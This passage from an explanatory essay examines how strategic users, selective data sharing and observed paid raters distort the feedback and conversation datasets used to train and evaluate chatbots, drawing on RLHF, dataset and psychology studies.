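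Participants who expected personal recommendations clicked like or dislike 3.6 more times on average than those whose behaviour would only teach the system about the general population. They also skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants gave up some enjoyment of the songs to sift through music quickly and give the algorithm more information. Experimenter demand effects are unlikely to explain all of this, because participants also made more use of controls that weren't in the instructions, such as pausing and jumping ahead.

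Much of this strategic behaviour may have been honest. Someone who clicks "like" on more of the songs they enjoy gives the system more accurate information about their taste. But some participants described sending false signals. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear similar bands, and others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones.

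In the survey, 47% of participants reported behaving strategically on the services they used in everyday life. This figure is rough, partly because the question gave examples of such behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes. The researchers also had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it classified as strategic varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

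### When raters want different things

RLHF usually trains one model for everyone, whereas a music service can give each listener different songs. Raters who disagree about how the shared model should behave therefore each have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mathematically.

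They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect a better result by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Let *Jᵢ* be how much rater *i* values the trained model. The condition for every rater is:

*expected Jᵢ after honest ratings ≥ expected Jᵢ after false ratings*

A training method is strategyproof if honest ratings serve a rater's own interests at least as well as dishonest ones, assuming everyone else's ratings stay the same. Such a method gives raters no selfish reason to lie, but it doesn't guarantee a good model.

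A rater can exaggerate even if he can only pick the better of two answers. The usual formula in RLHF assumes that people choose less consistently when their preference is weak. If a rater values one answer half a point more than the other, the formula predicts that he will choose it about 62% of the time. A rater who picks it every time will appear to have a much stronger preference.

In an example adapted from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the driver cares only about how cautious medical answers are, and another rater cares only about how warm they are. The developer wants the answer with the highest total value.

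| Answer | Caution | Warmth | Value to the driver | Value to the other rater | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the model learns to give answer A. If the driver instead rates as though he dislikes warmth as much as he likes caution, his apparent value for A falls to zero. The apparent total for A is then 0.5, and B wins with 0.75. The driver gains 0.25 points from his false ratings, and the other rater loses 0.5.

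Two recent RLHF methods designed for raters with differing preferences are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. For one of them, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their worst case, the rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, because it comes with an answer he slightly prefers. The result then provides almost nothing that the other raters value.

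A strategyproof method gives raters no incentive to misreport their preferences, but it can lose much of the benefit that the best model would provide. With *k* raters, any such method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/*k* of that benefit.

The proof treats training as an election in which the raters are voters and the possible answers are candidates. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three candidates can win under a voting rule, and no voter can ever gain by voting dishonestly, then one particular voter decides every election.

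This method can choose an answer that is much worse for the raters as a group. Suppose the deciding rater values answer A at 1 and answer B at just under 1, while the other nine value A at almost nothing and B at just under 1. The method chooses A, for a total value of about 1, when B would have given nearly 10. Choosing the deciding rater at random doesn't remove the problem, because each rater might have a different favourite but the same second choice.

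Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of an answer, then uses the median weight for each feature. Suppose five raters weight caution at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the fourth rater exaggerates his weight to 400, the average rises from 3 to 82.2, but the median stays at 3. The method also allows cautiously for errors in the estimates.

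It is only approximately strategyproof, because those errors leave a small incentive to lie. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons he makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. With more raters and more comparisons from each, the trained model approaches the best one.

The main assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature of the answers independently. This may be unrealistic for a chatbot, since a more cautious medical answer is often also longer and less warm. The method also needs many comparisons from each rater, which paid raters can provide but ordinary users who rarely give feedback can't.

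These results describe what strategic raters could do in theory. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test whether real raters behave this way. To manipulate the training this precisely, a rater would need a good idea of how it works and what the other raters want. The experiments by Treiman and colleagues suggest that many people don't calculate that carefully.

### One user among millions

The driver has very little influence on a model that millions of people share. If a developer collects 100,000 ratings of answers to health questions, his one false thumbs-down changes the share of negative ratings by 0.001 percentage points. His click has almost no chance of changing the answer he gets next year, so a selfish user has almost no reason to rate strategically, however strong his preferences, and might not bother to rate at all.

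Many people vote in national elections even though, by the same reasoning, nobody should. Clicking takes almost no effort, and people may want to express a view or contribute. Some users also believe that they have influence as a group. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one such user: "We all shape the behavior of ChatGPT through our interaction patterns".

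Strategic feedback from a group is a much bigger problem for a developer than one person's false rating. If people misreport in different directions for unrelated reasons, many of the errors will cancel out. But if 3,000 of 100,000 raters give a thumbs-down to answers they found useful, because they all think chatbots should refer people to doctors more often, the negative share rises by three percentage points. They don't have to coordinate, only share an opinion or a folk theory about the algorithm. How much this would change a reward model is a separate question.

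A paid rater may have far more influence over the system than an ordinary user, because a developer might rely on a small team whose members each make thousands of judgements. But the rater may not care much about the answers, and could lose work if a supervisor notices an odd pattern in their ratings.

Personalisation gives ordinary users a stronger reason to act strategically. If a chatbot remembers what a user has said and adapts to it, that user's feedback no longer has to outweigh anyone else's. One complaint about long answers may shorten every answer the user gets from then on. In support of this, Cen and colleagues found that participants gave more feedback when they expected personal recommendations than when they were only teaching a system about the general population.

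Treiman and colleagues, by contrast, found no such difference between people who trained an AI for themselves and people who trained one for others. The subject matter may explain this, since many people think everyone deserves a fair offer but few feel a duty to improve a stranger's playlist. If so, users might try to teach a shared chatbot about safety, politics or fairness, and save their feedback about style for a chatbot that remembers them.

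A personalised chatbot also removes the conflict between raters. The driver has no reason to exaggerate his dislike of warmth if nobody else's preferences count. He may still hide things from it, as the person in the cat video example did. If he mentions his drinking once, the chatbot might bring it up when he asks for a recipe or help planning a weekend away, and he could leave it out for that reason alone. One of Cen and colleagues' participants searched for embarrassing things only in a private browser window, to avoid related advertisements afterwards.

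A chatbot's memory can cause trouble for a developer who also uses personal feedback to train a shared model. The driver reads answers on his phone between deliveries, so he might give every long one a thumbs-down, expecting the chatbot to learn his habits. If the developer adds those ratings to everyone else's, the driver's personal request becomes evidence that people in general prefer short answers.

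## Which conversations and ratings reach the dataset

The driver's complaints about long answers mislead the developer because they enter the shared dataset. Missing conversations and ratings can also mislead a developer, through selection bias. If people mostly withhold embarrassing or risky conversations, the dataset will contain too few of them.

### How conversations drop out

Opting out of training excludes everything a person writes from then on, including mundane requests such as recipes. Temporary chats and deletion exclude single conversations, and people presumably choose which ones based on their content. Someone with a good enough computer can also run a model locally, so that no developer receives the conversation or learns that it took place.

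Moving to a different account can instead make a conversation available for training. If the driver doesn't want his employer to see his question about the tremor, he may ask it from his personal account, where the developer can usually train on it.

Opting out of training probably changes the mix of topics less than deciding chat by chat what to share. In the UK survey by Malki and colleagues, 7.1% of users had opted out. If they write 7% of all conversations, and 20% of their conversations are sensitive compared with 10% of everyone else's, excluding their conversations lowers the sensitive share only from 10.7% to 10%.

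Now suppose users decide separately for each conversation whether the developer can keep it. Of 1,000 conversations, 100 are sensitive. Users let the developer keep 40% of the sensitive ones and 90% of the rest, so the dataset contains 40 sensitive conversations and 810 others. The share of sensitive conversations falls from 10% of the original conversations to 4.7% of the dataset.

Statisticians call the probability that a given conversation enters the dataset its propensity. If *s* is the true share of sensitive conversations, *a* is their propensity and *b* is the propensity of the rest, then:

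*share in the dataset = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)*

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the result. A developer who loses half of the conversations on every topic still measures the share correctly. The developer in the example keeps 85% of all conversations, but their measured share is off by more than half because the losses are uneven.

The developer can't discover the error by studying the 850 conversations, because they would look the same if only 4.7% of conversations had been sensitive to begin with and users had withheld all kinds at the same rate. If the developer knew how often users withheld each kind, it could correct the percentage by giving the sensitive conversations more weight, but to estimate those rates it would need to know what the missing conversations were about.

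Even then, the 40 sensitive conversations that remain may differ from the 60 that are gone. People who leave a conversation about drinking in the dataset may drink less than people who delete one, or may know less about who can read what they wrote.

### What users of the main datasets knew

Researchers have gathered real conversations in several ways, and users didn't always know equally well that this was happening. WildChat's users knew the most. Before typing anything, they agreed to let researchers collect their chats anonymously in return for free access to OpenAI's models through a website other than OpenAI's. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) explains that the collection also included technical details sent by users' browsers.

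LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations with 25 models from a public demonstration site and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same message. Visitors presumably came to try out models, so they may have asked trick questions that they wouldn't ask a chatbot they relied on.

In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) criticize most such datasets because participants know someone is watching. They instead collected conversations that people had shared through public links on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They found the links by searching the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages.

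People usually finish a conversation before sharing a link to it, so collecting shared links should reduce the effect of observation on what they type, though some may have planned to share from the start. The resulting sample is strongly selected, because people choose which conversations to show others.

Users who shared a link didn't necessarily mean to publish the conversation. *Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, reports that the platforms gave little privacy guidance when they introduced sharing, and that search engines indexed some of the links. The study analysed 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini and found private information that posed a risk in 8% of them. In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. People who share a chat for its useful opening may have forgotten what they disclosed later.

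Donated chat histories come closest to showing what people type when they don't expect a researcher to read it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people in the United States and four European countries through Prolific. The donors used the right of access in European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, and received $5 for donating them. Most of the conversations took place before the donors could have known about the study.

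Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used a similar method in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*. They recruited people who do small paid tasks online, two thirds of them men. Names and contact details were removed on the donor's own computer before upload, which may have reassured some people who would otherwise have refused.

ShareLM falls between WildChat and these donations. It offers a plug-in for people who volunteer their chats, and it brings together other open datasets. People who install the plug-in know about the collection before their later conversations, unlike people who donate old chat histories.

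The datasets also differ in size and in who is missing:

| Dataset | Conversations | People or chats missing |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2025 version | 4.7 million | Anyone who rejected the terms; the public version also leaves out chats flagged as toxic |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | Anyone who didn't use the demonstration sites |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | Chats that nobody shared, or whose links the researchers couldn't find |
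| Karnam and colleagues | 138,231 | People with fewer than 100 conversations or 90 days of activity, and people unwilling to donate |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 | People outside the recruitment site, and people unwilling to donate |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | About 1.1 million, with one message from each | Users who opted out of training, declared minors, logged-out users, deleted chats, closed or banned accounts, and business plans |

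Of these, donated histories are the best place to find people who have opted out of training. Opting out doesn't delete saved ChatGPT history, so users can still export and donate it. Researchers who asked donors about the setting could compare conversations from those who opted out and those who didn't. Deleted chats would still be missing, and nervous donors could delete more before requesting the file.

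### Who is missing from company statistics

Chatterji and colleagues excluded opted-out users and deleted chats as one of their privacy protections. OpenAI (2026) also excludes opted-out users from Signals, its continuing series of usage statistics, and lists this among the "additional user protections". The exclusion makes the statistics less representative, though it would be hard to criticise the company for respecting users' choice. OpenAI emphasises a different limitation, the absence of business use.

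More recent statistics still have that gap. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 from the free and paid plans that individuals manage. It excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data probably under-represents business and technical use.

Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and concluded that such use was fairly small. Selection could have lowered this share. If these messages were only four-ninths as likely as others to enter the sample, as in the example of the 1,000 conversations, the true share would be about 4.2%. For the true share to be 10%, they would have to be less than a fifth as likely to enter.

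Even with fairly strong selection, these messages would therefore still be a small minority, although the share would differ from 1.9%. The calculation can't account for people who wanted to discuss a relationship but never typed the question.

Anthropic's tool Clio omits groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, so a rare subject can be missing from its statistics even if nobody withheld anything. Opting out of training probably had little effect on Clio's first results, because Tamkin and colleagues published them in 2024, before Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default.

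### Why the datasets disagree about topics

Several teams have used OpenAI's topic groups, so some of their figures are roughly comparable. The OpenAI figures count messages worldwide, while the WildChat figures cover 37,845 conversations from Australia between April 2023 and July 2025. The last column includes only messages from shared ChatGPT links.

| Topic | OpenAI, July 2024 | OpenAI, mid-2025 | Australian WildChat | Shared ChatGPT links |
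|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 29% | 14.7% | Not given |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 33.2% | 10.6% |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% | 20.2% | 34.2% |
| Technical Help | 12% | About 5% | 9.0% | Not given |

There is mixed evidence on whether WildChat's users held back because they knew researchers would collect their chats. They asked for practical guidance, which includes personal advice about health, about half as often as ChatGPT users in general. But self-expression accounts for 16.7% of the Australian WildChat conversations, against 7.5% in the global OpenAI figures that Ma and colleagues use for comparison. Self-expression also includes small talk and role play, so the higher figure doesn't show that WildChat's users confided more.

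Karnam et al. and Yan et al. both cite the observer effect as a weakness of existing datasets, but neither team measured it. The datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect.

WildChat's users differ between countries. Ma and colleagues compared conversations from five countries, all gathered under the same terms, and found that the share related to work ranged from 40.9% in the United Kingdom to 83.8% in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. In the Australian conversations, Persian was the most common language after English, at 11.3%, a mix unlike that of Australia as a whole. Free access without an account may attract people who can't pay for ChatGPT or can't get it.

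The product also affects topics. Among the shared links, 63.3% of messages to Perplexity, which is designed for web search, were requests for information, compared with 34.2% for ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, while an Anthropic study found that 33% of work-related Claude conversations did. Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the products' different users, and note that the Anthropic study counted only conversations that might involve a job.

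The date of collection may matter most. Self-expression generally made up less than 10% of the Australian WildChat conversations in 2023 and most of 2024, but reached 60.1% in June 2025. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a change within individuals too. Between 449 donors' first three active months and their last three, typically 20 months apart, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose by 13.7 percentage points. These donors had no study in mind when they wrote, so a dataset from 2023 would differ from one from 2025 even if the same people contributed to both.

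Karnam and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison by selecting 300 of WildChat's heaviest users. These users had almost as many conversations each as the donors, but averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 for the donors. The WildChat users may have been more guarded, or they may have used WildChat's site for quick tasks and had their longer conversations elsewhere.

The figures for toxic messages are another reason for caution. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.9% in ShareChat. WildChat had the highest share even though its users had agreed to have their conversations collected for research. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that anonymous, unrestricted use skewed WildChat towards certain users and toxic conversations. Anonymity may also have made people less concerned about being observed. By contrast,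 few people would share a link to a conversation that makes them look bad.

### Who agrees to contribute

The terms researchers set when they ask for conversations affect who takes part. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg tested this in *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, using descriptions of hypothetical studies in which people would talk to a chatbot. They varied seven features, including how sensitive the topic was, who ran the model, how long the researchers kept the data and whether the conversations would train a model. This gave 864 possible studies, and each of the 157 participants judged 12 of them.

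People were more willing to take part if the researchers anonymised the data and asked for explicit consent. They were also more willing if their conversations would be used for training or personalisation. They were less willing if the researchers would keep the data longer or give more people access. Having a company run the model instead of a federal body did not make them less willing.

The result for training fits the UK survey, in which only 9% of users were quite or very concerned about training. It also suggests that a dataset could attract people who like the idea of teaching a model and may therefore give more strategic feedback than most users. However, Alzughbi and colleagues measured responses to short descriptions, and people who approve of a study in principle may reconsider when asked to upload three years of their own chats.

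Sensible consent terms can't remove all the selection either. Even under the same promise of anonymity, the driver has more to lose by donating a chat history than someone whose history contains nothing embarrassing. The $5 that Karnam and colleagues paid may be enough for that person but not for the driver.

### Who leaves a rating

A conversation that reaches the dataset may contain no judgement of the answers. People have to stop what they are doing to give an explicit rating, and most have little reason to. Developers seldom publish how often users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it is hard to say how rare ratings are.

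The rarity of ratings is a problem mainly when the people who rate aren't typical. Suppose 10,000 people receive an answer and 8,000 of them are satisfied with it. If 1% of the satisfied people and 4% of the dissatisfied people rate it, the developer gets 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, which suggests that 50% of people were satisfied when 80% were.

The developer could still rank two answers correctly if people were equally inclined to rate both. Both would get too small a share of thumbs-up, but the answer that satisfied more people would get the larger share. The ranking can fail if one answer makes people less willing to rate. For example, the driver may like an answer that asks how much he drinks, but leave it unrated because he knows a thumbs-up can release the whole conversation for training. A general answer about caffeine wouldn't give him that reason to hesitate, so it could collect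 more thumbs-up even if people found it less useful.

OpenAI can also look for satisfaction in what people write next. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier that labelled interactions good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message, if there was one. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for images and other media. The answers may have been better in conversations about feelings. But people may also be more likely to say thank you in those conversations, while someone whose code works can close the window without replying.

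### What a missing copy means

Wang and colleagues analyse the same problem in implicit feedback, using copying as their example. They assume that a user copies an answer only if he likes it and is also inclined to act:

*chance of a copy = chance that the user likes the answer × chance that he acts on it*

Suppose 80 of 100 people like an answer to a factual question, and half of those 80 copy it. The log shows 40 copies. If 80 of another 100 people like a comforting reply about a break-up, but only one in 20 of those 80 copies it, the log shows four. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as a failure would score comforting replies low, even though just as many people liked them.

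Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates both chances for each answer and uses them to interpret the missing copies. If *y* is the chance that a user likes the answer and *t* is the chance that he acts, then:

*chance that someone who didn't copy the answer liked it = y(1 − t) / (1 − y·t)*

About 67% of the people who didn't copy the factual answer liked it (40 of 60), as did 79% of those who didn't copy the comforting reply (76 of 96). Training then counts each missing copy as part success and part failure, in those proportions. The method alternates between updating these estimates and updating the models that produce them.

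Wang and colleagues prove that this removes the bias if the estimated proportions are correct, but these are hard to estimate. Four copies per 100 people could mean that 80% liked the answer and 5% of those people copied it, or that 5% liked it and 80% of those people copied it. Counts of copies can't distinguish these cases, so the method must rely on patterns across many questions and answers.

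The researchers tested the method on three public datasets that already contained ratings of the answers. They simulated users who acted on some answers and not others, then checked the reward model against ratings they hadn't altered. The method predicted those ratings more accurately than existing methods did, but the test involved no live users.

Observation would make the estimates harder to make. ImplicitRM uses the text of the question and answer to estimate how likely people are to act. That text doesn't show whether the user is on a shared account or thinks his employer can see what he copies. Two people could type the same question and like the same answer, but only the one who feels unobserved might copy it.

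### What developers lose when users stay silent

AI systems can now judge many answers, so a developer might hope to use their judgments in place of the missing feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much users' comments add. They took complaints and corrections from real English conversations in the ShareLM collection and asked models to improve the original answers, with and without seeing the user's comment.

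A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the user's comment and 89% with it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. These percentages are rough because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. The researchers also made four flawed versions of each of 500 good answers, each with a different kind of error. The judging model agreed with annotators much more strongly on these. Simulated feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

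The researchers took real conversations in which the large model had fixed the problem only after seeing the comment, and showed an AI judge both versions. The judge preferred the corrected one in only 34% of cases. So if wary users leave without explaining what went wrong, an AI judge may not supply the missing feedback, and it may choose the answer they would have complained about.

Much of what users say is also unsuitable for training a shared model. A classifier judged that only 47.9% of the comments should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest included personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. All the comments came from people whose conversations had entered an open dataset, so the study can't show what people who stayed out would have said.

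### When people's accounts differ from the logs

Surveys can reach people whose conversations are missing because they opted out or deleted their chats. But people may misreport their use, and researchers can check their answers only if they have logs.

In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), researchers asked participants how they used AI before analysing their donated conversations. Only 12 of 52 correctly named their most frequent use. Participants particularly under-reported asking AI subjective, personal questions. When such a use was among a person's top three in the logs, they ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Having the AI make a decision was the most common use in the logs but came third in people's own accounts.

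The researchers suggest that people may not realise how often they let a chatbot decide things for them. Some may also have been embarrassed to admit it. But these people agreed to donate their conversations, so they were probably less embarrassed than those who refused.

*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) surveyed 166 teachers in Sierra Leone who had access to a chatbot and matched 122 of them to its logs. The teachers reported more use than the logs showed. They may have exaggerated to please the organisation that provided the chatbot, but the logs were also incomplete. In a later survey, 40% of respondents said they had lent their phones to other teachers so those teachers could use the chatbot. A teacher who borrowed a phone could truthfully report use that was not logged under her own name.

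## What ratings given under observation measure

Developers avoid some of these gaps when they pay people to rate answers, because they can choose the questions and get a judgement on every one, however embarrassing the topic. But paid raters always know that someone will look at their work, so a developer can't compare their ratings with those the same raters would have given unobserved.

### How paid raters work

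Lambert describes the raters' written instructions as intricate and full of corner cases and priorities. During a typical six-week contract, the developer can object to one week's ratings and the supplier can correct the raters before the next. Raters may therefore learn what the developer likes from corrections as well as from the instructions.

Besides checking whether raters agree, the developer can mix in test items whose right response it already knows. Raters who can't tell which items are tests have reason to treat every item as one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend showing raters 5–8% of their items twice and excluding or reviewing raters whose answers differ too much. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project.

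There is less public evidence about what raters stand to lose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarise reports of low pay, insecure contracts, high workloads and little support across data work. Most evidence on psychological strain is about people who moderate content or label unsafe material, with much less about people who compare chatbot answers. Many raters probably worry about losing work if they fail checks, but nobody has published how often this happens.

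Lambert notes that some early projects had raters compare answers on an eight-point scale with no middle option, then reduced each rating to which answer the rater preferred. A rater who sees no difference between two answers must still choose one, and an obvious way to choose is to guess which one a reviewer would approve of. Observation may therefore influence ratings most where raters' own preferences are weakest.

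### Following instructions and guessing what a reviewer wants

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the van driver's question about his trembling hand. The guidelines require health answers to explain when to see a doctor, and only one of the two does. The rater finds the other more readable, but she picks the one that meets the requirement, as the developer wants.

Both answers to the next driver's question mention a doctor, but one discusses the driver's drinking frankly and the other avoids it. The guidelines don't cover this. The rater thinks the frank answer is more useful, but she picks the other because a reviewer once marked her down for choosing something blunt. The developer then records her guess about a reviewer's taste as her own preference.

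These two choices look the same in the data. To tell them apart, a developer would have to change the guidelines or the reviewer and see which choice changed. Even then the distinction would not be sharp, because guidelines can't cover everything and a good rater tries to work out what the developer would want in a new case. A good rater is also guessing, but about the purpose of the rules, whereas the rater in the example was protecting herself.

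Agreement checks can reward this kind of self-protection. Suppose five raters judge the second pair and four privately prefer the frank answer. Each expects the others to choose the evasive answer, so all five choose it. The developer then records a unanimous preference for the evasive answer, although only one rater prefers it.

### Do raters have the preferences they record?

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether raters' answers reflect preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold or had formed on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They sort ratings into four types and suggest a different treatment for each.

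The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person scored the same answer to the same message more than once.

| Type of response | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
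| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask the question better and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact: the task itself went wrong | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, which may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

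The researchers propose four tests of whether a preference is genuine. A rater should give similar scores to the same item at different times, to the same content in different words, and to the same pair of answers in either order. Her scores should also be consistent across items that involve the same value.

They checked whether PRISM ratings were consistent over time, looking closely at 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical item differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These classifications were judgement calls, and earlier parts of the conversation could explain some of the differences, since PRISM's raters were scoring whole conversations. But it is hard to see what preference would lead someone to score the same greeting both 10 and 100.

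The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the analysis used only seven pairs of requests, three of which the researchers considered equivalent, and one researcher decided how each pair should compare.

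The overall rate of inconsistency is uncertain. When the same person rated two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. But a robustness check with many more pairs gave about 55% for PRISM.

### What happened when the researchers removed inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the labels a developer would use. They simulated panels of five raters and labelled a PluriHarms request harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed this label for 18.6% of requests.

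The appendix describing the simulation gives counts instead. The label changed for 17 requests when panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The researchers don't explain there how these counts produce 18.6%. The more consistent half also rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. The abstract presents this as the shift from removing inconsistent raters, but if the two halves are equal in size, removing one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

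A bigger concern is how this part of the study measured inconsistency. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

*inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected from a random selection of the rater's scores*

A low ratio means that the rater gives similar scores to requests on the same theme, even though those requests may differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 90 to a request for self-harm methods and 10 to a question about supporting a friend who self-harms will look less consistent than someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm, although both of the first rater's scores are sensible. This could also help explain why "consistent" raters found requests more harmful.

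The 18.6% figure is therefore good evidence that harm labels depend on which raters a developer keeps, but weaker evidence that the removed raters had no real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

### A stable answer can still be a socially approved one

Ghafouri and colleagues tested consistency. They didn't compare people who felt watched with people who didn't, and their tests would miss many of the effects observation could have.

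Suppose a rater believes that reviewers like answers that send people to a doctor. She gives these answers 80 and franker ones 40, although she privately prefers the frank ones. She will give the same scores next month, because her belief about reviewers hasn't changed. Her scores also won't change if the question is reworded or the answers are swapped, and they will be consistent across health topics. She passes all four tests, so the developer treats her scores as genuine preferences.

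The researchers acknowledge a related limit. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable, even if the developer meant something else. They suggest interviewing raters or comparing how different groups respond to the same items. Interviews might reveal misunderstandings, but a rater who is trying to please a reviewer may try to please an interviewer too.

Removing inconsistent raters could even increase the influence of observation, because a rater who follows a simple rule for staying out of trouble may be more consistent than one who judges each case separately. Wrongly calling a request harmful may also feel safer than wrongly calling it harmless, which would fit the finding that consistent raters were stricter. But those raters may equally have had firm, strict views of their own, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

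The repeated items are themselves a form of monitoring. If raters learn that some items come back, they may try to remember their earlier score instead of judging the answer again. A developer would then see better consistency without getting better judgements.

### The hypothesis that working conditions push raters the same way

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that shared working conditions could also lead raters to agree for the wrong reasons. Raters often work for the same supplier, with similar hours, rules and exposure to upsetting material. If these conditions affect raters' emotional state, and that state affects which answers they prefer, many raters' judgments could shift in the same direction. Adding more raters under the same conditions would not cancel out the shift.

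They predict that raters under sustained strain will favour emotional support answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, offer unconditional validation and take longer to suggest practical help. The strain might carry over from labelling unsafe content or come from the conversations the raters compare, some of which involve abuse or suicide.

This hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no measurements of raters' states, and they say that direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers is limited. They propose measuring how models respond to distressed users, but acknowledge that this couldn't show where a model's style came from. A company might have chosen to make its chatbot warm. The most direct test would check whether a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material, but only developers and their suppliers have the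 data.

Strain and observation are different, but they could affect ratings in the same way. If hundreds of raters report to the same few reviewers, they may all learn to avoid the same kinds of answer. Comparing raters with one another would not reveal this, because they would agree.

### When accountability improves judgement

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or decisions to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it increases bias.

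An earlier experiment shows how much people's answers depend on their audience. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised some participants complete confidentiality. They told the others they would have to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the other half afterwards.

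The researchers scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who considered only one side got 1, and someone who saw two sides without connecting them got 3.

| Expected audience | Attitude, from 1 to 7 (7 = most liberal) | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.80 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
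| A liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

*The attitude scores are for participants who wrote down their thoughts first.*

People who knew their audience's views moved towards those views. Those who didn't know thought in a more complex way, apparently to anticipate objections from either side. Once people had committed to a position, accountability made their thinking simpler, as they looked for reasons they had been right.

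Conformity appeared only among people who wrote down their thoughts first, although the researchers had expected it to be an automatic shortcut. These participants seem to have imagined the other person's view of the issue and partly adopted it. Asking raters to think before they choose may therefore not prevent conformity if they already know what the reviewer wants.

Raters learn a good deal about their audience from the guidelines. The experiment suggests that raters will conform on the points the guidelines cover, which is usually what the developer intends. On other points, raters who don't know the reviewer's taste may think harder. But if they have to explain an answer they have already chosen, they may put their effort into defending it.

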